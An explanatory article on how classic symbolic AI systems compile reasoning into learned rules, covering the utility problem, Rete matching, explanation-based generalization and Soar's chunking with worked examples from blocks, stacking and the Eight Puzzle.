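# How reasoning is compiled into learned rules: explanation-based learning, chunking and the utility problem

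## Deliberation, rules and the reasons for storing results

An artificial agent can choose what to do by deliberation, reasoning step by step from what it knows, or by applying a rule that links a kind of situation directly to an answer. A family of AI systems, most of them from the 1980s and early 1990s, combines the two. When such a system reasons its way to a result, it stores the result as an if-then rule, which it applies in similar situations later instead of repeating the reasoning. A rule made this way is a compiled rule.

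The idea of storing results is older than the systems that made it well known. In *Cognitive Economy in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Lenat, Hayes-Roth and Klahr (1979) pointed to STRIPS, a robot planner of the early 1970s, as a program that kept pieces of its plans for later use. They complained more generally that programs compute a result, use it once, discard it and then compute it again. This matters more when the result takes more computation, and the kind of reasoning these systems do often takes a great deal.

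### Search and its cost

Much of this reasoning is search. A programmer describes a problem by its states, which are the possible situations, and its operators, which are the steps that turn one state into another. The program then looks for a sequence of operators that leads from the current state to one that meets the goal.

Toy problems with children's blocks are the traditional illustration. In one, block C sits on block A, block B is beside them on the table, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The only operator picks up a block with nothing on top of it and puts it on the table or on another clear block. The legal first moves are C to the table, C onto B, and B onto C. The shortest solution takes three moves (C to the table, B onto C, A onto B). A program that tries everything has to check 3 sequences of one move, 10 of two moves and 31 of three, and exactly one of those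 31 produces the tower.

A computer can check thirty-one sequences easily, but the number grows quickly. If every state offers b options (the branching factor) and the solution is d steps away (the depth), there are bᵈ sequences of that length. With three options per step, there are 27 sequences at depth 3, 59,049 at depth 10 and about 3.5 billion at depth 20. Many sequences lead to the same state, so a program can save effort by recording the states it has already visited. Three blocks have only 13 possible arrangements, but ten have almost 59 million, so even with this record the search can grow quickly as blocks are added.

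Knowledge about which moves are worth trying has an equally large effect in the other direction. A rule that safely rules out one of the three options at every step cuts the twenty-step search from 3.5 billion sequences to about a million. Rules that always pick the right move eliminate the search, leaving only twenty decisions.

### Production systems

The rules in question are usually productions: if-then rules whose conditions a program tests against a store of current facts, the working memory, and whose actions change that store. Doorenbos (1995), in *Production Matching for Large Learning Systems*, gives a small example, again with blocks. Working memory holds nine facts, each consisting of an object, an attribute and a value: B1 is on B2, B2 is to the left of B3, B3 is red, and so on. One production looks for a stack of two blocks to the left of a red block. It has three conditions:

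- some x is on some y
- that y is to the left of some z
- that z is red

The letters are variables, which let one rule cover any blocks that stand in the right relation, whereas a rule that named B1, B2 and B3 would cover only one case. The program must find a value for each variable and use that value wherever the variable occurs. Here x = B1, y = B2 and z = B3 satisfies all three conditions. B1 is also on B3, and B3 is to the left of B4, so these blocks satisfy the first two conditions, but they fail the last because working memory contains no fact that B4 is red.

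Finding such values is called matching, and is itself a small search. Of the nine facts, four record what rests on what, two record what is to the left of what, and two record that something is red. A matcher that tried every combination would check 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 to find the one that fits. More conditions and more facts multiply the combinations, much as depth and branching do in the search for a plan. Doorenbos notes that in a sufficiently expressive rule language, matching even a single rule is NP-hard, so no known method avoids explosive growth in matching time in the worst case.

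A production system matches its rules against working memory, fires one or more of those that match, and repeats the cycle with the updated facts. The classic design selects and fires one matching rule per cycle. Soar, an architecture for building agents that dates from the early 1980s, fires all the matching rules in parallel and chooses between possible moves in a separate step. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) describes a blocks task in which one rule might propose unstacking a block, another might reject any move that disturbs a finished part of the tower, and a third might issue the motor command once the system has selected a move. A rule can therefore carry out a step or guide the search by proposing or rejecting steps.

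In most such systems only a few facts change between cycles, so matching every rule from scratch each time would mostly repeat earlier work. The standard remedy is Rete (Latin for "network"), an algorithm that Charles Forgy developed in the late 1970s. Rete stores the results of earlier matching in a network and updates them when a fact is added or removed. The first part of the network sorts facts by the single conditions they satisfy, so that all the "on" facts are in one memory and all the "red" facts in another. The second part joins these memories in turn, checks that the variables agree, and stores each combination that satisfies the first two conditions of a rule, then the first three, and so on. In the blocks example, the network already holds the failed attempt (B1 on B3, B3 to the left of B4) as a partial match. If someone paints B4 red, the matcher compares the new fact with the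 stored pairs and completes the match without rechecking the earlier conditions. Rules that begin with the same conditions share the same part of the network, so the matcher checks those conditions only once.

### When storing pays

A program that compiles a result does the reasoning once, along with some extra work to make the rule. In every later situation, it must then do a small amount of work to test the rule's conditions, even when the rule turns out not to apply.

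A little algebra makes the bargain plain. Say that making the rule costs C, that testing it costs m in each situation, that it fires in a fraction p of situations, and that each firing saves reasoning worth S. Over N situations the net gain is

N(pS − m) − C.

If the reasoning takes a second and the test a millisecond, the rule saves time only if it fires in more than one situation in a thousand. If it fires in one situation in a hundred, it saves nine milliseconds per situation on average, so a rule that took 0.9 seconds to make has saved that much time after a hundred situations. If it fires in one in ten thousand, the system loses time for as long as it keeps the rule. A learning system also acquires many rules, and the time spent testing them adds up. Doorenbos describes how the increase in time per step can outweigh the reduction in the number of steps, so that the system becomes slower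 as it learns. Researchers call this the utility problem.

The formula ignores the possibility that a stored answer will become outdated. Lenat and colleagues proposed a rule of thumb that accounts for this. It multiplies how often the program needs a result by how much computation it takes to reproduce, then divides by how often the result changes. If the number is high, the program should store the result. They applied the principle in Eurisko, a program by Lenat that looked for new concepts and heuristics. With each stored value, Eurisko recorded how long the computation had taken, how much memory it had used and when it had happened. A later request could specify when to accept the stored value. In one example, the program would accept it if recomputing seemed likely to take more than 200 milliseconds or more than 40 memory cells, or if the value was less than three work cycles old. Otherwise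 it would compute a new one. Compiled rules in most later systems carry no such record and apply whenever their conditions match.

All of this assumes, as Lenat and colleagues state explicitly, that the environment does not change its character too much or too fast. Past experience can show that a rule would have helped, but there is reason to expect it to keep helping only if the environment stays similar.

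A designer need not compile everything. In *Applying Knowledge Compilation Techniques to Model-based Reasoning*, Keller (1991) suggests compiling the small set of rules that covers, say, 95 per cent of the problems and leaving the other problems to slow reasoning, though he concedes that it may be extremely hard to tell in advance which rules those are. Heckerman, Breese and Horvitz, in *The Compilation of Decision Models*, treat the choice of what to compile as a decision problem. For a choice between two actions, they give procedures for selecting the observations to include in a table that maps situations to actions, weighing delay at run time against memory use.

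### Degrees of compilation

"Knowledge compilation", the usual name for this process, has two meanings that are largely unrelated in practice. In computational logic, it means translating a logical formula into another form, such as a binary decision diagram, in which a program can answer certain questions about the formula quickly. In research on learning agents, it means any automatic transformation of explicit but inefficient knowledge into a more efficient and less explicit form. Keller reports that Neves and Anderson coined the term in 1981 in their work on how people acquire skills, and that a workshop in 1986 broadened it to this second meaning, which covers compiled rules. The term deliberately compares the process to ordinary software compilation, in which a compiler turns source code that people can read into machine code that runs fast.

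Russell (1989), in *Execution Architectures and Compilation*, treated the difference between source and compiled knowledge as a range rather than a sharp line. He classified knowledge by how directly it bears on successful action, from fully declarative (facts from which an agent must still work out what to do) to fully compiled. Different mixtures of these classes give different ways of reaching a decision, which he called execution architectures, and compilation is whatever transforms one class into a more efficient one. Russell and Eric Wefald developed the scheme in a 1991 book. According to Furcy's (1999) summary of the relevant chapter, the uncompiled end combines several kinds of knowledge with the principles of decision theory, while the other end consists of purely reactive agents, whose rules match directly against sensor input. Compilation can also combine two pieces of knowledge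 of one kind into a third of the same kind, as when a planner merges two actions into a larger one.

On this view, deliberation and condition-action rules are different ways of using the same knowledge, and one agent can have both. In *Planning Using Multiple Execution Architectures*, Ogasawara and Russell (1993) built an agent with four implementations of the function from percepts to actions, which differed in speed and correctness. They tested it on examples from the control of an autonomous underwater vehicle. A higher-level process estimated whether further planning was worth more than acting on the current default plan.

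Russell's abstract describes compiled forms as "(approximately)" equivalent in behaviour to the knowledge they come from. Some transformations preserve content exactly. A system that only stores the answers it would have reached anyway learns nothing new, but it gives those answers sooner. Other transformations discard information to gain speed. Keller describes a clear case, a prototype that produced diagnostic rules for a wheel assembly on the Hubble Space Telescope. The assembly's spinning rotor turns the telescope, and temperature sensors sit near the components that give off heat. Under one of the rules, a certain bearing is faulty if its sensor reads high while two neighbouring sensors read normal.

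The prototype can derive this rule from a model of the device and the general principle that a component is at fault if its own sensor reads abnormally while the sensors of all other heat sources that could influence that reading are normal. To identify those sources, the program calculates the thermal resistance along each path from a heat source to a sensor and excludes sources whose resistance is above a cut-off chosen by an expert. For this bearing, it excludes the motor and the telescope's exterior door, which heats up in the sun. The resulting rule needs only three sensor readings and no thermal calculations. In principle, though, an exceptionally hot motor could trigger the rule while the bearing was sound, and reasoning from the full model might have caught the mistake.

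Researchers disagreed about whether the speed comes from the new form or from the lost detail. According to Keller, Randall Davis, a critic of this line of work, argued that speed depends mostly on how much detail a model contains, and that rewriting a model as rules gains little by itself. Keller replied that compilation includes dropping detail and that changes of form ought to help as well, but he admitted that there were too few experiments to settle how much. Davis's scepticism on that point was reasonable in 1991, because a rule has no built-in advantage over other representations and its benefit depends on the program that matches it.

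Compilation also has drawbacks that running-time measurements do not capture. Lenat and colleagues list interpretability, interruptibility and ease of modification among the things a program loses when it compiles a sequence of actions, and Keller includes reduced transparency in his definition of compilation. The bearing rule contains no thermal resistances, so an engineer who reads it cannot tell why it ignores the motor. Keller and Lenat and colleagues all recommend keeping the source material. Lenat and colleagues suggest storing each result with the path that led to it and, where possible, the conditions under which it will cease to hold. Keller's compiler keeps its intermediate thermal models, and he argues that a system should be able to use them to reconstruct the justification for a suspect rule and find the approximation that made it wrong.

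## Explanation-based generalization: turning one proof into a rule

A stored plan that names particular rooms, doors and boxes is useful only when the same things are in the same places again. *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) describes how the robot planner STRIPS dealt with this by replacing the names with variables before storing the plan.

### Macro-operators in STRIPS

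Ellman (1987) works through a small example in the survey *Explanation-Based Learning*. The robot is in room R1, a box is in room R2, and door D1 joins them. The goal is to have a box in R1. STRIPS finds a plan with two steps: go through D1 into R2, then push the box through D1 into R1. Before it applies a step, it proves that the step's preconditions hold and records what each proof relied on. The push requires the robot and the box to be in the same room. The box was in R2 from the start, and the first step put the robot there.

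To generalize the plan, STRIPS first replaces the constants with variables. This version is too general, because it allows the robot to enter one room and push an object that is in another. STRIPS then reruns the original proofs, step for step, on the version with variables. Wherever an original proof matched two expressions, the new proof matches their general counterparts, which forces some of the variables to be equal. For example, the room that the robot enters must be the room that holds the object. The final room can still differ from the room where the robot started, and the two doors can be different. The object need not be a box, because no precondition requires one. The result is a macro-operator for entering a neighbouring room and pushing any object there through any of the room's doors.

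Fikes and colleagues describe the stored plan as a single macro action that STRIPS can use, whole or in part, in later problems. Ellman points out that STRIPS never collapses the plan into one operator. It keeps the table of steps and dependencies and applies the steps one at a time, which also lets it pick out a useful part of the sequence. A 2026 blog post that borrows the paper's title, *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, argues that the paper's ideas about acting, planning and learning have lasted.

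### Four inputs

In the early 1980s DeJong, Mitchell and Silver independently built larger programs that learned by analysing why a single example worked. Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli (1986), in *Explanation-Based Generalization*, then proposed one method, EBG for short, that was meant to cover most of these programs. It takes four inputs:

- **Goal concept:** a definition of what the system should learn to recognize, in terms that it cannot test cheaply.
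- **Training example:** one case that satisfies the definition.
- **Domain theory:** facts and rules from which the system can prove that the example satisfies it.
- **Operationality criterion:** a statement of which terms the finished rule may use.

Explanation-based generalization produces a rule whose conditions are operational, cover the training example and are sufficient for the goal concept. The explanation is the proof that connects the example to the goal concept.

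Without the operationality criterion there would be nothing to learn, because the definition of the goal concept is already correct and its only flaw is that the system cannot use it efficiently. Mitchell and colleagues took the idea from earlier work by Mostow, who called a procedure operational for a given agent and task if the agent can apply it to that task. In their examples the criterion amounts to a list of permitted predicates: those that describe the training example, plus a few others that are easy to evaluate, such as "less than".

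### Safe to stack

Their best-known example concerns when it is safe to stack one object on another. By definition, it is safe to stack x on y if y is not fragile or x is lighter than y. The training example is a red box, OBJ1, on a blue end table, OBJ2. The box has a volume of 1 and a density of 0.1, and the description also includes such details as who owns each object. The domain theory contains three rules that matter here:

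- An object with volume v and density d weighs v × d.
- An end table weighs 5, by default.
- If one object's weight is less than another's, it is lighter.

The system first proves that the example is safe. The box weighs 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 and the end table weighs 5, so the box is lighter and the stack is safe. This proof uses the box's volume and density, and the fact that OBJ2 is an end table. It does not use the colours, the owners, or even the fact that OBJ1 is a box, so the system drops these.

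It remains to decide how far the surviving facts can vary. Replacing only the names OBJ1 and OBJ2 would give a rule for objects with a volume of exactly 1 and a density of exactly 0.1. Replacing every constant would lose the 5, which the rule needs for its comparison. Several early programs did assume that swapping constants for variables was enough, and Mitchell and colleagues use this example to show that it is not. Their method instead starts from the general goal and works backwards through the rules in the proof, a procedure called goal regression. At each step it replaces a statement with the conditions under which the corresponding rule would establish it:

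1. It is safe to stack x on y if x is lighter than y.
2. That holds if x weighs w₁, y weighs w₂, and w₁ < w₂.
3. That holds if x has volume v and density d, y is an end table, and v × d < 5.

Every term in the last line is operational, so the system stops there and stores the compiled rule: if x has volume v and density d, v × d is less than 5, and y is an end table, then x is safe to stack on y. The product v × d comes from one branch of the proof and the 5 from another. A program that generalized by comparing many examples would have to consider a vast number of simpler, irrelevant features before reaching a condition this complicated.

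The same procedure can produce search-control rules. In another example from the paper, the goal concept is the set of integrals for which it helps to begin by moving a constant outside the integral sign. The training example is ∫7x² dx, which the program LEX2 solves by moving the 7 outside and then integrating x². Regression through both operators shows that the first move is useful whenever the integrand is a number times x to some power other than −1. The exception comes from a condition on the operator that integrates powers, so the rule includes it even though the program was given no integral containing x⁻¹.

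### DeJong and Mooney's alternative

The stacking rule is narrower than the theory behind it. DeJong and Mooney (1986), in *Explanation-Based Learning*, consider a theory that also gives ashtrays a default weight of 1. The system can then prove that an ashtray of unknown density is safe on an end table, but the learned rule does not apply because it requires a volume and a density. It has this requirement because the original proof happened to calculate the box's weight from those two numbers.

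The problem is worse in DeJong and Mooney's own work on GENESIS, a program that reads stories. In one story, John captures Mary at gunpoint, telephones her millionaire father, and exchanges her for $250,000. A concept of kidnapping that kept every step of this explanation would require a telephone and a father. The plan only needs someone rich and close to the victim to learn the terms. They therefore organize the domain theory into schemas, which are general descriptions of how to achieve a goal such as capturing someone or striking a bargain. Where the story fills in a known schema in an ordinary way, their method removes the details and keeps the schema. Capturing Mary at gunpoint becomes "capture", the telephone call becomes "communicate", and the father becomes anyone with a close relationship to the victim.

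DeJong and Mooney's method can also improve on an example. Suppose a robot watches an expert assemble a small bench using three slow straight-line movements and then a rotation. EBG would store all four actions, since all four appear in the explanation. If the robot already has a faster action that achieves the same result as the first three, DeJong and Mooney's method replaces them with it.

To make these changes possible, the system keeps two lists of variable bindings while it builds a proof. The specific list ties the proof to the example (x is OBJ1, v is 1), while the general list holds only the bindings that the rules impose on one another, such as w₁ is v × d. Applying the general list to the proof produces the general version. To remove a step, the system retracts the bindings that the step added. For example, if it removes the step from volume and density to weight, the stacking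 rule requires only that x weigh less than 5, and it covers the ashtray. But the system then has to work out the weight every time it tests the rule. Zito-Wolf (1991), in *Book Review*, discusses this case and finds little evidence that expanding every condition into its simplest terms is the best policy. That seems right, since which rule is better depends on how often the system meets objects whose weight it must find some other way.

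The two lists also avoid a mistake in the 1986 version of EBG, which generalizes a rule's conditions but not its conclusion. DeJong and Mooney's example is a proof of suicide from a theory about killing in general. The conditions correctly describe one person, y, but the conclusion still has the form "x kills y", with x standing for anybody, so the rule is overgeneral even though the proof is valid. Other researchers had fixed this by rerunning the proof from the generalized conditions to find the proper conclusion. Mooney and Bennett (1986) compared their own generalizer with EBG and the STRIPS algorithm on examples from several domains, and Krawchuk and Witten (1988) built generalization into the inference engine, so that the system generalizes as it reasons. Rosenbloom and Laird (1986), in *Mapping Explanation-Based Generalization onto Soar*, describe Soar's chunking as a similar but not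 identical mechanism.

DeJong and Mooney also doubted that a fixed list of predicates could define what is operational. Proving that 2 + 2 = 4 is easy and proving Fermat's last theorem, then an open problem, is not, yet both goals use the same predicate, "provable". In their version, a goal is operational if the system has a schema for achieving it, so the set of operational goals grows as the system learns. The PRODIGY project later proposed judging operationality by the time a rule actually saves.

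### What the proof guarantees

At every step of regression, the system replaces a statement with conditions from which the domain theory can derive it. The system could therefore repeat the proof for any x and y that meet the final conditions, with the new objects in place of the old. The rule is a theorem of the domain theory, so it never gives a false answer if the theory is true. According to Zito-Wolf, Steven Minton, who built PRODIGY's learning component, showed that a version of the method yields the most inclusive correct rule that keeps the structure of the original proof.

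The proof guarantees that the learned rule is correct when it applies, but not that it covers every case. By definition, anything can be safely stacked on an object that is not fragile, such as a sturdy shelf. The stacking rule does not apply to the shelf because the proof used the other condition in the definition. A system needs further examples to cover the cases a rule misses.

Schrödl's *Explanation-Based Generalization in Game Playing* measured how many positions a rule learned from one example could recognize in the chess endgame of king and rook against king and knight. One goal concept was a position that the side with the rook can win in exactly three plies (single moves by either player). The first example was a pin, in which a piece shields its king from attack and cannot safely move. The rule learned from it ignored details such as the number of empty squares between the pieces,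 and it recognized 186 of 1,000 winning positions drawn at random. After six examples, the learned rules recognized 90 per cent. Schrödl also reports that the program learned from the first example needed only 3.9 per cent of the original theory's computation on a test set of winning positions. That figure overstates the benefit because it includes the positions that the program tried and failed to recognize.

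### Equivalence with partial evaluation

Partial evaluation, a technique programmers already had, does much the same thing. It takes a program and whatever is known about its input in advance, carries out the steps that depend only on that information, and leaves a specialized program to do the rest. If a domain theory is a logic program and the goal concept is a query, partial evaluation replaces the query with the conditions of a rule that would answer it, then replaces those conditions in turn, and stops at terms designated to be left unexpanded. Goal regression follows the same steps, and the operationality criterion determines where it stops. Zito-Wolf credits Kedar-Cabelli and McCarty in 1987 and van Harmelen and Bundy in 1988 with making the equivalence precise, and complains that researchers had not appreciated it enough.

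The remaining difference between EBG and partial evaluation comes from the training example. The stacking theory has two ways to find a weight, from volume and density or from the default for end tables. A partial evaluator with no example would expand "x is lighter than y" in all four combinations. One of them compares two end tables, both with the default weight of 5, so it requires 5 to be less than 5 and can never apply. With ten ways to find a weight, there would be a hundred combinations. EBG expands only the combination that occurred in the example. Mitchell and colleagues agree that examples are unnecessary in principle, but defend them because they limit the expansion in this way. A system that worked out every possible structural description of a cup would in effect be designing every possible cup, including many that nobody will ever make.

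A full expansion by partial evaluation covers every case, so it can replace the original definition, whereas EBG has to keep the definition for cases that its rules miss. *Lazy Partial Evaluation*, a 1992 paper by Clark and Holte, combines the two techniques. Their system expands only what its examples lead it to explore, but it also generalizes and stores the proofs that failed. Together, the stored proofs are equivalent to the original definition, so the system can discard the definition without using the large amount of memory that a full expansion needs.

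### Whether the system learns anything

Dietterich (1986), in *Learning at the Knowledge Level*, argued that in one important sense a system learns nothing when it derives a rule that follows from what it already knew. He used Allen Newell's idea of describing a computer system purely by its goals and knowledge, as an ideal rational agent, without regard to how it works inside. Such a description assumes that an agent who knows some facts also knows everything that follows from them. LEX2 starts with all the standard operators of integration, so at this level it already knows how to solve every integral that those operators can solve. Practice makes it faster without changing what it knows at this level. Dietterich called this kind of improvement symbol-level learning.

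He contrasted it with knowledge-level learning, in which a system gains knowledge that did not follow from what it already knew. If a database contains the rule that all men are mortal, it learns in this sense when a user tells it that Homer is a man. The program AQ11 also learned in this sense when it inferred rules for diagnosing 15 soybean diseases from 290 examples of diseased plants. Its rules went beyond the examples, so they could have been false. A purely deductive system with no outside source of facts can only work out the consequences of what it already knows.

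Mitchell and colleagues accepted the premise but called the conclusion "somewhat misleading". A grandmaster clearly knows more about chess than a beginner who has learned the rules, even though the rules logically determine the best strategy and so, in principle, contain everything there is to know about the game. Dietterich considered the same case as an objection to his own view and found the result "very unsatisfying". He responded by dividing the grandmaster into two parts. One knows the rules and could in principle search every line of play, and its knowledge never changes. The other stores patterns for recognizing good and bad positions, and its knowledge grows.

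The dispute depends on whether an agent is assumed to know every consequence of what it knows. No real agent does, and one with limited time effectively doesn't know a consequence that it cannot derive before it has to act. DeJong and Mooney similarly point out that because a system's resources are limited, learning lets it handle correctly some cases that were previously beyond it, so its answers change as well as its speed. Examples can also extend what a system can handle. Ellman notes that it is easy to check that eight queens on a chessboard do not attack one another and much harder to find such an arrangement. A system that receives a solution from a teacher can explain and generalize it even if it could not have found it.

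Dietterich's distinction still identifies a real limit. The stacking program will never learn that end tables weigh 7 instead of 5, however many boxes it examines. Zito-Wolf observes that this limit applies even to PRODIGY, which has theories of both the domain and its own problem solver, because everything it learns must follow from those theories.

### Imperfect domain theories

A rule is therefore only as reliable as its domain theory, and Mitchell and colleagues admitted that it was unrealistic to expect a good enough theory for most real tasks. They distinguished theories that are incomplete, inconsistent or intractable. Even the stacking theory is inconsistent. For an end table with a volume of 2 and a density of 0.2, the first rule gives a weight of 0.4 and the default gives 5. The compiled rule contains only the default, so under it a box that weighs 3 is safe to put on this table,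 although the theory can also be used to show that the box is heavier than the table.

A theory can also be consistent but wrong. In an earlier program by Winston and others, an object counted as liftable if it was light and had a handle, a connection the program took from suitcases. By this standard, a small pail with a suitcase handle is a cup, although the hand holding it gets in the way of drinking. A theory that ruled out every such interaction would make each proof extremely slow. DeJong and Mooney preferred to reason with the simple theory and, when a rule failed, to go back through its proof, find the step responsible and repair the rule. This works only if the system has kept the proof, and they knew of only one program that might already do it.

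Where a theory is incomplete, there may be no proof to generalize. We cannot use economics to prove that a given stock had to double in a year, but we can use it to judge that the company's cash reserves are more relevant than the president's middle initial, which narrows the search for a pattern. Lebowitz's program UNIMEM instead looked first for regularities in the voting records of members of Congress, such as support for farm subsidies among midwesterners, and then tried to explain them using its domain theory. The explanation helps to weed out coincidences, but the resulting rule lacks the guarantee that a proof would give.

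Chess is the standard case of a theory that is complete and correct but intractable. Its rules determine whether any opening move leads to a win or a draw, but no one could carry out the proof. Mitchell and colleagues suggested reasoning from approximations, such as that a king surrounded by many friendly pieces is safe, but left open how a program could tell when to trust them. Even short proofs about chess are awkward, because a winning move has to work against every reply, including those that did not occur in the example. An earlier program by Tadepalli considered a single line of play and corrected its rules after they led to a mistake. Schrödl kept the guarantee that a winning move works against every reply by extending the method to failed proofs as well as successful ones, so that a rule also captures why the opponent's replies do not work. Even with only four pieces on the board,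 Schrödl's hardware could not support a full study of wins more than five plies deep.

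## How Soar turns a solved subproblem into a rule

Explanation-based generalization needs someone to supply a goal concept, a training example and a list of operational terms. A Soar agent gets all three from its own work. When its rules do not determine what to do next, it sets up a subproblem to work that out. The answer it reaches serves as the goal concept, its current situation as the example, and the facts already in working memory when it got stuck as the operational terms. Soar then makes a rule that produces the answer directly from those facts.

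Soar's designers call this chunking, a term from psychology for treating a familiar pattern as a single unit. *Chunking in Soar* (Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell, 1985) explains that Newell and Rosenbloom had earlier used chunking to model how people get faster with practice. The group built it into Soar in early 1984. According to *Varieties of learning in Soar* (Steier, Laird and colleagues, 1987), they later adopted the hypothesis that chunking alone was sufficient for all learning. Soar has since gained other learning mechanisms, including reinforcement learning.

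### The decision cycle

Soar performs every task by selecting and applying operators. In Laird's description of the current version, each cycle begins with input from perception. Every rule that matches then fires to draw an inference, propose an operator or compare operators that other rules have proposed. One rule's firing can make others match, so this phase continues until no new rule matches. A fixed procedure then selects one operator. Rules that test for the selected operator apply it, and Soar sends any motor commands to the outside world.

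An inference or a proposal lasts only while the rule that made it matches. If a robot has a rule that proposes moving forward when its path is clear, the proposal disappears once an obstacle comes within range. But the changes that a selected operator makes to working memory stay until something removes them.

Rules compare operators by creating preferences. An acceptable preference makes an operator a candidate, and a reject preference eliminates it. Other preferences rank an operator as better or worse than another, as best or worst, or as indifferent, meaning it does not matter which the agent picks. Because the rules fire independently, one rule may reject an operator that another accepts, and two rules may rank the same pair of operators in opposite ways.

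Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom (1987) describe in *SOAR* how the selection procedure combines these preferences. Rejection overrides acceptance. One candidate dominates another if it ranks higher by some preference and lower by none, and the procedure discards every dominated candidate. If one candidate remains, Soar selects it. If several remain and the preferences make them all indifferent to one another, Soar picks one at random. It never treats two operators as equally good merely because no rule has compared them. When the preferences needed for a choice are missing, Soar stops to work out which candidate to choose, and it can learn from the result.

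### Impasses and substates

A point where the rules do not settle what to do is an impasse. In the 1980s, Soar selected problem spaces and states by the same procedure as operators, and its designers distinguished four kinds of impasse: ties, conflicts, rejections and failures to change anything. The current version selects only operators, and the Soar manual lists three kinds. Each tends to produce a different kind of rule:

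| Impasse | Typical work in the substate | Rule learned |
|---|---|---|
| No rule proposes an operator | Devise an operator that suits the situation | Proposes that operator |
| Several operators are available and the preferences do not decide between them | Compare them, often by imagining their effects | Search-control rule that ranks them |
| Soar has selected an operator but has no rules that carry it out | Carry it out through smaller steps | Applies the operator directly |

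The last kind can also occur simply because an action takes time in the outside world, in which case the agent usually just waits.

When Soar reaches an impasse, it creates a substate, a new state in working memory linked to the state where the impasse arose, called the superstate. In the substate, the agent can use everything in the superstate and can propose, select and apply operators without disturbing the original task. For instance, a robot may select the operator "fetch" but have no rule that carries it out. In the substate, other rules propose remembering the robot's location, finding the object, going to it, picking it up and returning. Some of these steps may lead to impasses too, so substates can form a stack.

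A result is anything that a rule in the substate adds to the superstate, such as a preference, a new fact or a motor command. An impasse ends as soon as a decision becomes possible in the superstate, and Soar then removes everything in the substate except the results. A decision can also become possible without a result from the substate. If an agent is considering which of several blocks to move and someone takes away all but one, only one proposal remains, and Soar removes the substate.

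### From a result to a rule

To make a rule, Soar has to find out which facts in the superstate a result depended on. Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom (1990), in *The Problem of Expensive Chunks and its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness*, illustrate the procedure with a schematic example. Before the impasse, working memory contains six facts, A to F. Four rules then fire in the substate. One uses A and B to produce G. Two others use C, D, E and F to produce H and I. The last uses H and I to produce J, which is the result. Soar works backwards from J:

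1. The rule that produced J tested H and I.
2. H and I exist only in the substate, so Soar looks up the rules that produced them. Those rules tested C, D, E and F.
3. C, D, E and F existed before the impasse, so the search stops there and they become the conditions.

The new rule is

C & D & E & F → J.

This procedure, called backtracing, resembles goal regression, except that it follows the rules that fired. The chunk leaves out A, B and G because J did not depend on them. The next time C, D, E and F all hold, the chunk produces J immediately, so the impasse does not occur and the intermediate conclusions H and I never appear in working memory.

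The version of Soar that produced the 1985 results used a cruder method. It turned every earlier fact that any rule in the substate had tested into a condition of the chunk, so in this example the conditions would have included A and B. If the agent had explored a dead end, the chunk also required the facts the agent had tested there. Laird and colleagues had an experimental version with backtracing at the time, and backtracing was part of the standard system by 1987.

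The conditions still refer to particular objects. Soar labels each object in working memory with an identifier, such as B1, and creates a new identifier whenever the object reappears. A chunk that mentioned B1 would almost never fire again, so Soar replaces identifiers with variables. The original method replaced every occurrence of an identifier with the same variable and required different variables to match different objects. Laird and colleagues described this as guessing which objects had to be identical and which had to be distinct. They preferred conditions that were too strict to ones that were too loose, since the agent could learn another chunk if the first was too narrow. The method left names and numbers unchanged.

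A chunk is general mostly because it leaves out every fact that the reasoning did not use. If it relied on variables alone, it would apply only to a new copy of the original situation.

### A chunk from the Eight Puzzle

Much of the early work on chunking used the Eight Puzzle, which has eight numbered tiles and one empty cell in a three-by-three frame. A move slides a neighbouring tile into the empty cell. In their 1987 paper, Laird and colleagues follow one chunk from beginning to end. The puzzle starts with the rows 2 8 3, 1 6 4 and 7 _ 5, and the goal is 1 2 3, 8 _ 4 and 7 6 5.

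Three moves are possible: tile 6 down, tile 7 right, or tile 5 left. If no rule ranks them, a tie occurs. In the substate, Soar tries to evaluate each move. No rule does this directly, so a second impasse follows, and in the second substate Soar makes the move on an internal copy of the board. Its rules score a move as 1 if it puts a tile into its proper cell, −1 if it takes a tile out of its proper cell, and 0 otherwise. Moving the 6 down scores 1, and the other two each score −1. Soar creates preferences for moving the 6, which resolves the tie.

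The score of 1 is a result, so Soar traces it back and builds a chunk. In ordinary language, the chunk has three main conditions:

- Soar is evaluating a move in the Eight Puzzle.
- The move would slide some tile into the empty cell next to it.
- In the goal arrangement, that tile belongs in that cell.

If these conditions hold, the chunk gives the move a score of 1. The conditions do not include the number 6, because Soar checked only that the same tile appeared in both places. They also leave out the rest of the board. The chunk therefore covers any tile and any pair of neighbouring cells, even though Soar learned it from a single example.

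Laird and colleagues point out that any flaws in the scoring method also carry over into the chunks. For example, a move that puts a tile in place is not always a step towards the solution, but the chunk rates such a move as highly as the original evaluation did.

A 1984 experiment measured the effect of chunking on whole problems. Without chunking, Soar examined 20 states on the way to one solution. With chunking, it examined 15, because rules learned from the early moves already helped with later ones. When it tried the problem again, it examined only the 10 states on its path to the goal. In a separate test, Soar first learned from a puzzle with different starting and goal arrangements and then attempted the original problem. It examined 16 states instead of 20, so rules learned on one puzzle helped with a new one.

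### Macro-operators made of separate rules

Laird and colleagues gave chunking a harder test on the same puzzle by trying to reproduce a result by Richard Korf. In the Eight Puzzle, a player usually cannot put a tile in place without disturbing the tiles already placed. Korf had written a program that learned macro-operators, which are sequences of moves that may disturb those tiles but put them back by the end, with one more tile in place. A table of 35 such macros, indexed by the tile to place and its current position, is enough to solve the puzzle from any of the 181,440 arrangements that have a solution.

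In Soar, Laird and colleagues added operators for placing the blank, then tile 1, then tile 2 and so on. Soar had no rules for carrying out these operators, so each led to an impasse, and Soar searched the resulting substate for a suitable sequence of ordinary moves. Whenever it had to choose between moves, it compared them in a further substate. When a search succeeded, Soar created a chunk for each choice along the path, and each chunk selected a move for a certain kind of position.

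Soar therefore stored a macro-operator as separate chunks rather than as a sequence. Each chunk selected a move, and the resulting board position triggered the next chunk. This let different macros share chunks. For example, two moves bring the blank from the top right corner to the centre. The second is the move Soar would make if the blank had started just to the right of the centre. The same chunk selects that move in both cases because the chunk tests only the current board.

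Laird and colleagues calculated how many chunks the whole table would need with different amounts of sharing:

| Sharing between macros | Chunks needed |
|---|---|
| None | 230 |
| None, but with a rule against undoing the previous move | 170 |
| Macros with the same ending share chunks | 112 |
| Macros for the same tile also share chunks if they are rotations or reflections of each other | 83 |
| Macros for different tiles share chunks in the same way | 61 |

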